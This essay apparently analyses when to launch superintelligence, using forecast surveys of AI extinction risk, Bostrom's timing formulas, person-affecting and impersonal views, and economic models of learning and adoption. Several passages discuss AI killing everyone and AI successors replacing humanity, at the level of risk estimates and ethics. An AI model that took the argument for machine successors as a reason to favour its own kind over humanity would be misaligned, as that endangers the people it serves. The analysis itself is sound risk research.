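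Newer forecasts cover somewhat different events. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. *The Extinction Tournament* explains that "extinction" here meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For extinction caused by AI, Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. Subtracting the AI figures leaves roughly 3% and 0.6% for extinction from other causes, or about 0.04% and 0.008% a year. These figures are crude because the difference between two medians need not be anyone's estimate. They also leave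 out permanent tyranny and other existential catastrophes that people would survive.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a more recent panel survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts from May and June 2026 about disasters that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 15% chance of such a disaster by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. That leaves 5% for other causes, or about 0.07% a year, but most of these disasters would not be existential. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median chance of extinction was about a ninth of their median chance of catastrophe, and experts' was three tenths of theirs. If those ratios hold here, δ is between 0.008% and 0.02% a year.

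On these estimates, a background risk of 0.1% is near the top of the range and 1% is far above it. The main reason to use a higher figure is Bostrom's view that background risk will grow as other powerful technologies appear. If the risk starts at 0.1% and rises by 3% a year, the best wait in the main example drops from 46 years to 29. If it falls by 2% a year instead, the best wait is 77 years and the chance of survival is 95.7%, only slightly higher than the 95.1% chance if civilisation never launches.

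A government may also use the wrong δ because it cares more about its own survival than humanity's. Suppose a government has a 1% chance each year of falling to a foreign enemy, and a successful launch would end that threat. With r at 5%, it would launch once the launch risk fell to 16.7%. If humanity's background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of survival is highest when the launch waits until the risk falls to 2.0%. If the launch risk starts at 20%, the government would launch after 3.6 years, and humanity's chance of survival would be 83.0%, compared with 93.6% if it waited for the 2.0% risk.

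Sharing a safety technique with such a government could backfire. With a launch risk of 25%, the government would wait about eight years, but if the technique cut the risk to 15%, the government would launch at once. Sharing the technique benefits humanity if the government was going to launch anyway, but harms it if other countries would have used those eight years to negotiate a much longer delay.

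### How dangerous would a launch be today?

There is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI kills everyone, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. The available estimates are the opinions of researchers and forecasters. People in the field call such an estimate "p(doom)", but they don't all mean the same thing by "doom".

The newest large survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has run such surveys since 2016. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented,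 since those companies now publish less at such venues.

The main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 round, and it is close to the definition of existential catastrophe used here. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

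If these answers are launch risks today, with a background risk of 0.1% and an r of 5%, the researcher who answered 1% should launch now, the one who answered 10% should wait 33 years, and the one who answered 25% should wait 51. A 25-fold difference in estimated risk therefore changes the launch date by only about 50 years. Doubling the launch risk adds just 14 years to the wait, because the engineers need that long to halve it again.

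The researchers estimated the chance of catastrophe given whatever actually happens, which may include decades of safety research or a successful ban. But p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if someone launches today. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, an 80% chance that someone will launch superintelligence 20 years from now, and a 20% chance that nobody ever will. The risk of that future launch must then be 12.5%. If r is 5%, the same launch today would carry a risk of 34%.

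McAleese makes a similar adjustment. Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from AI assumes that humanity makes a serious effort to reduce the danger, and McAleese thinks the risk would be much higher if someone built superintelligence straight away. For a launch in 2022 he guesses 50%, which is between Ord's 10% and the 90% or more that he thinks possible if nobody had done any safety research. He calls this estimate very uncertain.

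The survey answers could also overestimate launch risk, because they include catastrophes that happen long after a successful launch, for instance through misuse of the technology. Research before the launch might do little to reduce that danger.

The wording of the question can matter too, although it seems to matter little in this survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that researchers receive one of several versions at random, including one that asks about the next hundred years. In 2023, the median was 5% or 10% for every version. Other surveys ask about very different events:

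| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | The same | 2% |

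The two estimates of 10% are not equivalent, since civilisation could recover from losing a tenth of its people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses an even lower threshold for catastrophe, which could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. It reports that 272 experts in late 2025 gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. Because the threshold is so low, none of those numbers can serve as p₀.

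Estimates also depend on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before the discussion began, and their average was 50.5%. People who go to such an event are presumably more worried than most. Some researchers are just as worried. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50% and gives no date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That condition makes his figure closer to a launch risk than most of the survey answers are.

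Estimates of the risk from AI therefore range from well under 1% to 70%. The 20% in the main example is above the median researcher's answer and well below McAleese's guess for an immediate launch. It is a reasonable assumption, but other values also fit the evidence.

### How fast does safety work reduce the risk?

We know much less about r. To measure it directly, we would need the launch risk of the same system at two dates, and nobody can measure that risk at even one date.

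McAleese guesses that the launch risk falls by about one percentage point a year, from 50% to zero in about 50 years. He says progress might speed up because the number of safety researchers is growing and their work should become more relevant as they learn what kind of system people will build. It might slow down if they solve the easy problems first. He assumes that these effects roughly cancel, so the risk falls in a straight line, and adds that the average rate would be linear even if progress were uneven.

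The average rate at which risk falls doesn't help decide when to launch, because that decision depends on how much the next year of work would reduce the risk. Cutting the risk from 50% to 49% removes a fiftieth of it, while cutting it from 2% to 1% removes half, and there is no obvious reason why both should take a year.

The difference has a large effect on the answer. Suppose the launch risk starts at McAleese's 50% and the background risk is 0.09% a year, which roughly covers all of Ord's other dangers. If the launch risk falls in a straight line, the best wait is the full 50 years, and the chance of survival is 95.6%. If it falls at a constant proportional rate instead, with the same initial speed, r is 2%. The launch risk is then still 18% after 50 years, the best wait is about 123 years, and the chance of survival is 85.7%.

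Danger could fall much faster if AI companies can turn computing power into safety. In Gan's illustrative scenario, danger falls 57-fold in 17.2 months, which implies an r of about 280% a year, or a fall of 94% every year. With a launch risk of 20% and a background risk of 0.1%, the best wait would then be just over two years. If r were 2% a year, as McAleese's guess implies, the best wait would be 72 years. Neither value of r was measured, and they differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

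The surveys don't help here. The median answer to the AI Impacts question doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but that may not mean safety research is losing ground. Portfolio reports that researchers also came to expect an even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042 rather than 2047. Losing five years of preparation would by itself raise the risk at launch, though at an r of 5% only from 5% to 6.4%. People also tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the doubling may reflect a fairly small change of mind.

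Progress may also come in jumps. Suppose the engineers have to build a testing facility before they can learn anything, so the launch risk stays at 20% for ten years and then drops to 5%. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting for the facility raises the chance of survival from 80% to 94.1%. Under the simple rule, we would still launch today, because waiting one more year doesn't reduce the launch risk. The rule is reliable when progress steadily slows, but otherwise we have to compare all the possible launch dates.

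Some of the launch risk may be impossible to remove. If the risk falls at the usual 5% a year, but towards a floor of 5% instead of zero, the best wait in the main example is 42 years, almost the same as before, but the chance of survival is lower, at 89.3%.

### How much the answer changes

The next table shows the best wait for different values of the other two inputs, with today's launch risk fixed at 20%. The chance of long-run survival is in brackets.

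| Background risk per year | r = 1% | r = 5% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 301 years (96.1%) | 92 years (98.9%) | 30 years (99.7%) |
| 0.1% | 79 years (84.0%) | 46 years (93.6%) | 18 years (97.7%) |
| 1% | none (80.0%) | 3.6 years (80.3%) | 7.2 years (88.6%) |

The chance of survival depends only on today's launch risk and the ratio of r to δ. Multiplying both rates by ten therefore leaves that chance unchanged but makes the best wait ten times shorter.

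If the background risk is between 0.01% and 0.1%, which covers most of the estimates above, the best wait is anywhere from 18 years to three centuries. This is too wide a range to support any particular date. The case for waiting at all is much stronger. Some delay is worthwhile whenever

r > δ(1 − p₀)/p₀.

If the launch risk is 10% and the background risk is 0.1% a year, safety research has to reduce the launch risk by only 0.9% of its current value each year to justify a delay. Even McAleese's slow rate of progress would be enough. If the launch risk is 1%, the required reduction rises to 9.9% a year, so people who think AI is fairly safe have little reason to wait unless safety research reduces the risk quickly or the background risk is very low.

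Since the best launch risk, δ/(δ + r), doesn't depend on today's launch risk, a government could aim for a level of safety instead of a date. In the main example, it would launch once the risk fell to 2%, whether the risk started at 10% or 50%. It would still have to estimate r and δ, and the values in the first two rows of the table give targets from 0.05% to 9%. It would also need a way to tell when the machine had reached the target.

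## Does the answer change if only people alive today count?

In the main example of the last section, the launch risk started at 20% and fell by 5% a year, the background risk was 0.1% a year, and the best wait was 46 years. That wait maximises humanity's chance of long-run survival, but the calculation leaves out people who die of ordinary causes in the meantime. If a successful launch would lead to cures for cancer, heart disease and ageing, most of today's adults would die before the cures arrived.

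Bostrom counts those deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view for later work. In a note he posted with the paper, Bostrom says that work "might never get done". The paper also sets aside questions he calls "arcane", such as whether digital minds have moral status.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery is easiest to understand if only people alive today count. Without a major medical advance, they will all die within about a century, so even a dangerous launch can increase their life expectancy, as a dangerous operation can increase a patient's.

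His first calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

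If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97.1%.

If the treatments gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33.3%. The 97% figure therefore depends on AI ending ageing and on people valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one now.

Even when launching today is better than never launching, launching later may be better still, because the machine could be safer by then. At a launch risk of 97%, launching today gives the average person an expected 42 years of life, slightly more than never launching. If the risk falls by 5% a year, waiting 22 years and then launching gives about 564 years.

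The surgery comparison fits individuals much better than it fits humanity. Each of us has a fatal condition, but a background risk of 0.1% a year would leave humanity with another 1,000 years on average, and that risk might fall. A failed operation also kills only the patient, whereas a failed launch would prevent all later generations from existing.

### The timing formula

To find the best launch date, Bostrom gives each person a constant yearly risk of death, m₀, before the launch and a much lower one, m₁, after a successful launch. He sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the launch takes place at time t, a person's expected remaining years are

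E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁.

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the expected years of life afterwards. As before, the launch risk is p(t) = p₀e^(−rt). Setting the derivative to zero gives the launch risk at which to stop waiting,

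p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

and the best wait,

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

This is very close to Binder's rule, but it uses each person's risk of death instead of humanity's background risk. A negative answer again means launching now. In the main example, the first year of work improves the chance of a safe launch by 1.25%. That is more than the background risk of 0.1%, but less than the 2.5% of existing people who die each year in the model, so the best choice for existing people is to launch now.

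| Launch risk today | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for long-run survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 33 years |
| 20% | none | 46 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 65 years |
| 95% | 22 years | 78 years |

(Both columns use an r of 5%, and the last uses a background risk of 0.1% a year. One value in Bostrom's own table of waiting times is wrong. For a 95% launch risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

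In the 20% case, launching now gives the average person an expected 1,120 years of life. Waiting 46 years lowers that to about 462, because 68% of the people now alive would die before the launch. People who accept every number in the example can therefore disagree by almost half a century about when to launch, depending on whose lives they count.

The exact length of life after the launch matters much less here than in the first calculation. If a successful launch made people immortal, the risk at which to stop waiting would rise only from 32.4% to 33.3%. But if the launch gave people only 60 more years, that risk would fall to 11.1%, and the best wait in the 20% case would be about 12 years.

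Bostrom notes that effective anti-ageing treatments, if developed without superintelligence, could also postpone the best launch date considerably. If they cut the yearly risk of death to a tenth of his figure, the best wait in the 20% case would be 35 years, not far from the 46 years that are best for long-run survival. He treats such a breakthrough as a variation on his main model and doesn't estimate how likely it is. That omission matters a great deal if AI short of superintelligence could bring the breakthrough about.

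### Too many deaths in the early years

Assuming a constant risk of death treats a child and a 90-year-old as equally likely to die this year. It gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the next few years. At 2.5% a year, about 200 million people would die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population.

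This changes the answer in the 20% case. A year of safety work improves the chance of a safe launch by 1.25%, which is more than the 0.8% annual death rate, so even people who care only about those now alive should wait. If the death rate stayed at 0.8%, the best wait would be about ten years. The best wait is shorter than that because the death rate among today's population rises as they age. The gap between the two views remains large, but the "launch now" result in this example comes from a simplification in the model.

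### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then takes into account that people may care less about benefits in the distant future, expect life after a successful launch to be better as well as longer, and dislike gambling with their lives.

Suppose people discount future well-being by a rate ρ each year, and a year of life is worth q₀ before the launch and q₁ afterwards. The launch risk at which to stop waiting becomes

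p = [m₀ + ρ − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + ρ)] / (m₀ + ρ + r).

The table gives this risk for an r of 5%. At or below it, the best choice is to launch.

| Discount rate | Life afterwards is equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.4% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| 3% | 23.1% | 37.8% | 49.5% |
| 5% | 19.4% | 39.7% | 55.9% |

In the first column, discounting favours waiting. A successful launch mainly adds centuries of life far in the future, which are worth little today at a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, an expected 1,400 years of life has a present value of about 33 years, compared with 18 for the 40 years people already expect. Discounting also lowers the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching is better than never launching, from 97% to 44%.

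If life after the launch is much better, discounting has the opposite effect, because people are impatient for the improvement to begin. A better life raises the acceptable launch risk only up to a limit, which is 52.4% at a discount rate of 3%, because people who want to reach that future also have reason to make the launch safer.

Aversion to risk favours a longer wait. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He models this by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before, and takes the strength of the effect from studies in health economics. This lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4 if the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and life is twice as good after the launch.

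The effect is small partly because the assumed caution is mild. A person with these preferences would refuse Bostrom's coin flip but would accept an even chance of immediate death if winning made their remaining life 2.6 times as long. Many people would presumably refuse that too. The health studies concern much shorter lives, so their findings may not apply to gambling 40 years for a chance at 1,400.

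### Who has most to gain from an early launch?

The best launch time for an individual can be far from the average. With an r of 5% and no discounting, someone with ten years left to live does best if the launch happens once its risk has fallen to 66%, while for someone with 60 years left the 'best' level is 24%. Poor health and poverty favor an earlier launch, as old age does, because people whose lives are hard have less to lose and more to gain.

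Bostrom infers that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. He does not treat poor countries as an exception, because people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

The answer depends partly on what makes someone badly off. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. Although the 20-year-old has already had more life, Bostrom doesn't think the child has the stronger claim, since both would live equally long without the treatment.

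He also considers what he calls the "full cup" view, on which living much beyond 70 adds little to a life. This would favour a much later launch, because old people would have less to gain and young people could lose the normal lifespan they expect. Bostrom rejects the view because old age seems unattractive mainly for reasons that AI might remove, such as illness and loneliness. Even now, most old people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

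A stronger argument for delay appeals to the interests of the worse off. Bostrom mostly ranks people by how their lives would go without a launch. But if the launch fails, the worst-off people are the children it kills, since they have had the shortest lives. Anyone who gives priority to those whose lives actually turn out worst should therefore give extra weight to avoiding a failed launch. This could reverse Bostrom's conclusion when the launch risk is high.

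### Does the model postpone the launch for ever?

Since only existing people count, a future government could repeat the calculation for the people alive then. One objection is that it would always find the same reasons to wait. If the best wait is three years today, it would still be three years next year, and the launch would never come.

The formula doesn't work this way, because the launch risk falls during the wait. After s years the risk is p₀e^(−rs). Putting this into the formula in place of p₀ gives

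(1/r) × ln[p₀e^(−rs)(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] = t* − s.

With a launch risk of 50%, the best wait is 8.7 years. Five years later, the risk has fallen to 38.9% and the best wait is 3.7 years, so the best launch date is the same. This holds as long as the new generation has the same life expectancy and safety work continues at the same rate.

In a footnote, Bostrom mentions two other ways a delay might go on indefinitely. First, people may keep putting off anything unpleasant, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to go in a minute later. This could happen, but only if people abandoned their earlier plan without any new reason. Second, the decision may always belong to people young and healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades. In his basic model, this would delay the launch but not for ever, because a group with 60 years left to live would stop waiting once the risk fell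 to 24%, and so would any similar group that replaced it.

### What people want besides a longer life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that most people care about much more than their own well-being. He guesses that if you asked an average person what risk of everyone dying they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, the answer would not be 95%, 20% or even 1%, and that most people would find the question absurd. It seems plausible that many people would be horrified by the end of humanity for reasons unrelated to their own deaths.

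Bostrom thinks people's concern for one another roughly cancels out. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers. Haggstrom replies that this covers only people who are already alive. He also cares about future generations, and Bostrom's calculation gives that preference no weight.

In the 20% case with Bostrom's death rate, the first year of waiting shortens the average person's life expectancy by about 13 years and raises humanity's chance of long-run survival by 0.92 percentage points. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for people who value humanity's survival at least as much as about 1,400 years of their own lives. That is a high threshold, but with the real death rate, a short wait is justified even without any concern for future generations.

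People who care less than that might still accept some sacrifice. If they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy, the launch could wait about seven and a half years, and humanity's chance of survival would rise from 80.0% to 85.6%.

Bostrom warns that finding the best launch date all things considered means considering other important factors too. In reply to critics, he has said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He suggests treating it as one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where different ethical views hold seats and must compromise. He also argues that the person-affecting view is closer to ordinary politics than the impersonal view, because governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

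That seems true of most public spending, but it doesn't show that voters are indifferent to extinction. Someone can care much less about future people than about present ones and still care a great deal whether any will exist. In a moral parliament, the delegates who care about future people would presumably bargain for a longer wait, and how much longer would depend on how many seats they had.

Haggstrom also argues that nobody should take such a risk on behalf of the whole world without informed consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, and the surgery comparison is misleading on this point because a surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the operation would clearly lengthen the patient's life.

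### Fates worse than death

The basic model assumes that a launch either succeeds or kills everyone, but some people fear outcomes they consider worse than death. For example, powerful people might use AI to control everyone else permanently, or a badly designed system might keep people alive in misery. The medicine that would let people live for centuries after a successful launch could also prolong their suffering in these outcomes.

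The risk of a terrible life could change the comparison with never launching. Suppose the launch carries a 20% risk of extinction and a further risk, b, of a terrible life that lasts as long as a good one would have. If each terrible year is as bad as a good year is good, launching is better than never launching as long as b is below 38.6%. That limit falls to 7.0% if a terrible year is ten times as bad, and to 0.8% if it is a hundred times as bad.

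These outcomes don't always favour a longer delay, since a tyranny could also arise without superintelligence. But if more work before the launch would make them less likely, leaving them out of the model makes its estimate of the best wait too short.

### When the gains go to a few

Bostrom assigns everyone the same life expectancy after a successful launch. He mentions that citizens of the leading country, or people who take part in the launch, might benefit more than others, but he considers this outside the paper's scope.

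Suppose the new treatments reached only a tenth of the population. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so launching would raise the average as long as the risk was below 77%. But the other nine tenths would still have only 40 years, so any risk from launching would make them worse off. If everyone voted out of self-interest, this majority would reject the launch.

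Bostrom notes that the launch risk in the model can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. This creates a related problem, because a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people then counts the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Both would slightly raise average life expectancy. Almost everyone would regard the first as mass murder, but the second is worse for humanity's long-run future because survivors of the first could rebuild.

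Bostrom has replied to this objection that the calculation shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, and that some people care about unequal outcomes even when everyone has the same chance beforehand. These are good reasons to distinguish the two cases, but they are also reasons not to judge a launch by average life expectancy alone.

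### When wealth is the prize

Economists have studied a similar gamble in which the main benefit is higher consumption. In Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, a utilitarian planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, the γ of the earlier growth models.

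An illustration shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in it. The planner can switch the AI off at any time, after which people keep the consumption they have reached and face no further risk. If γ is 1, the value of running the AI for T years is proportional to

e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T).

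The first factor is the chance of surviving T years, and the second is the value of a year of life at the new level of consumption. Running the AI for another year is worth it as long as the gain in consumption (0.1) exceeds 1% of the value of life, so the planner stops when the value of life, 6 + 0.1T, reaches 10.

| γ | Best running time | Chance of extinction | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's |
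|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 33% | 55 |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4.4% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2.4% | 1.3 |

Even when the AI and its dangers are the same, the planner's choice depends on γ. With a γ of 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make people very rich. With a γ of 2, extra consumption soon adds little, so the planner stops after a few years.

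The length of the future doesn't affect this choice. A longer future makes extinction a greater loss, but it also gives people more years to enjoy being rich, and the two effects cancel. They cancel because, in the example, people never become rich without AI. If people would have reached the same wealth a century later anyway, AI would only bring it forward, and on the impersonal view that is worth very little compared with a long future.

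According to Bostrom, Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model by adding economic growth without AI and the possibility that pausing or investing in safety makes the AI less dangerous. Both changes should make a pause more attractive, since people would lose less by waiting and face less danger afterwards.

Jones also finds that the planner accepts much more risk if AI reduces ordinary mortality. In the example with γ = 2, unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, which would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14%. If AI also doubled everyone's remaining life expectancy, the limit would rise to 57%, because each added year of life counts as much as any other in this calculation, while extra consumption soon adds little.

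The second figure depends on counting the interests of people who already exist. If people lived twice as long but had proportionally fewer children, the total years lived would stay the same. A planner with an impersonal view might see little gain in longer lives, apart from less grief and illness.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes cases where a typical person would never develop transformative AI. A limit on the value of wealth is one way such a case can arise. In the example with a γ of 2 and no medical benefits, a person would refuse any launch with a risk above 14%, however rich it might make them. Much higher risks are acceptable in Bostrom's model, mainly because a successful launch would let people live much longer, and the model's allowance for caution reduces the value of those extra years only slightly.

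### Would AI successors count?

The impersonal case for delay also depends on a disputed assumption. The researcher Matthew Barnett argues that a strict utilitarian case for delay needs further assumptions about the value of AI successors. A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to enjoy the future, but AI systems that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation of their own. If those systems had good experiences, a strict utilitarian would have to count those experiences as much as human ones.

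Let a be the value of a future run by AI successors, as a share of the value of the future after a successful launch. A failed launch then loses only 1 − a of that value, so the effective launch risk is (1 − a) × p. In the main example, this changes the best wait as follows.

| Value of the AI successors' future | Best wait |
|---|---|
| As bad as the human future would be good | 60 years |
| Nothing | 46 years |
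| Half the human future | 33 years |
| 90% of the human future | 5 months |
| Equal to the human future | none |

One reply is that the successors might have no experiences. We may not know whether a very capable machine feels anything, and a galaxy full of unfeeling machines would be worth nothing to a utilitarian. Even conscious successors might pursue goals that have nothing to do with well-being, or create large numbers of suffering minds. But humans don't try to maximise well-being either, so we can't assume a human future would be much better.

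Uncertainty about a doesn't remove the case for waiting. If the successors' future is equally likely to be worth nothing or to be as good as ours, its expected value is half that of ours, and the best wait is still 33 years. The wait could also give researchers time to learn whether machines can have experiences. Delay is unjustified only for someone fairly confident that the successors would do at least about 90% as well as humans.

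Many people would reject the strict utilitarian premise. They want humanity to continue, and don't think a thriving civilisation of machines would make up for everyone's death. The person-affecting view gives those machines no weight because they don't exist yet, so Barnett's argument doesn't change Bostrom's waiting times.

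## Is it worth waiting to learn how dangerous the technology is?

The waiting times so far assume that the government knows its launch risk and how quickly safety work lowers it. If it doesn't know, it has another reason to wait, because the engineers might find out whether the machine is safe even if they never make it any safer.

Option value is the gain from keeping an irreversible choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry, for decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness. A developer who waits can still build next year, but one who builds today can't bring the wilderness back if people later discover it was worth more. Someone who compares only the average benefits of building and preserving overlooks the value of being able to act on what people learn later, so they will build too often, even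 if they don't mind taking risks.

### A machine that is either safe or fatal

Suppose the government's machine is equally likely to be safe or fatal, and no work can change which it is. There are two periods, and a test will reveal whether the machine is safe before the second begins. If the government never launches it, humanity has a 40% chance of long-run survival, because the other dangers may fade.

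| Option | Chance of survival if the machine is safe | If it is fatal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Never launch | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Test first, launch only if safe | 100% | 40% | 70% |

Without a test, the government would launch, since launching gives a 50% chance of survival and not launching gives 40%. Waiting for the test raises the chance to 70%, so the option value is 20 percentage points.

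This gain depends on having an alternative if the machine fails the test. If never launching made catastrophe certain, as it does when the background risk is constant, testing first would give a 50% chance of survival, no better than launching today. (A failed test could still help if it showed the engineers how to build a different machine.) The test is also worth little if humanity would almost certainly survive without the machine, because then even a safe launch adds little.

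An imperfect test is worth less. If it gives the right answer 90% of the time for both kinds of machine, the chance of survival is 65%. At 70% accuracy it is 55%, and at 60% the gain disappears. A test with 60% accuracy still provides some information, but information is valuable only if it can change the decision. A machine that failed this test would have a 40% chance of being safe, so the government would do just as well to launch it anyway.

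Waiting also adds background risk. If a perfect test takes ten years, testing first gives 69.0% instead of 70% when the background risk is 0.2% a year, and 60.9% when it is 2% a year. The 40% for never launching already includes the background risk. At 0.2% a year, the test could take about 255 years and still be worth waiting for.

### Why a more productive technology might call for slower adoption

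People can also learn about a technology while it spreads. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the model treats as a disaster. Sectors that use it then suffer damage in proportion to its capabilities, and some of them can't switch back.

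Nobody knows beforehand whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has the same chance of arriving each year, so each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In one illustration, the chance of an eventual disaster starts at 20% and falls to 8.4% after twenty years without one, and to 3.3% after forty.

A sector should switch when

Y₁ − Y₀ > μλη × [Y₀ / (ρ − g₀) + (D − 1) × Y₁ / (ρ − g₁)].

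Y₀ and Y₁ are the sector's output with the old and new technologies, and g₀ and g₁ are the growth rates of that output. The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the chance per year that it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is the old output the sector gives up plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new output. D is the total damage as a multiple of the new output, and ρ is the discount rate.

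The last fraction shows why faster growth can be a reason for slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate, ρ, at 4%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, the total discounted net damage from being stuck with it is about 71 times the first year's. If it grows by 3.8%, the total is 500 times the first year's, because the damage grows almost as fast as people discount it. Faster growth also reduces the proportional loss from delay. Missing the first year of output loses about 1.4% of the total value at the slower growth rate but only 0.2% at the faster one, for much the same reason that a short delay loses little when humanity's future is long.

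With damage of one to five times output, and half the sectors unable to switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. With the same numbers in the formula, the least dangerous sector would switch after about 18 years at the lower rate and about 9 at the higher one, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner. The most dangerous sectors should wait longer at the higher rate. Firms that bear only part of the damage will switch too early, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the chance of disaster is low enough.

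The result holds only if the damage grows with the technology's capabilities and exceeds its entire output. If the damage is smaller, a faster-growing technology should spread sooner. Faster adoption could also be right if regulation prevents misuse. In the model, the economy survives the disaster and sectors that kept the old technology are unharmed, so it isn't an existential catastrophe. By contrast, a failed launch of the government's machine would harm everyone.

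For a launch decision, the most important assumption is that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But a machine that stays switched off for forty years will cause no disaster in that time whether it is safe or fatal, so the absence of a disaster is no evidence that it is safe.

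### If people learn only by using it

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In his two-period model, if a technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so the harm can't be discovered in that period if nobody uses the technology.

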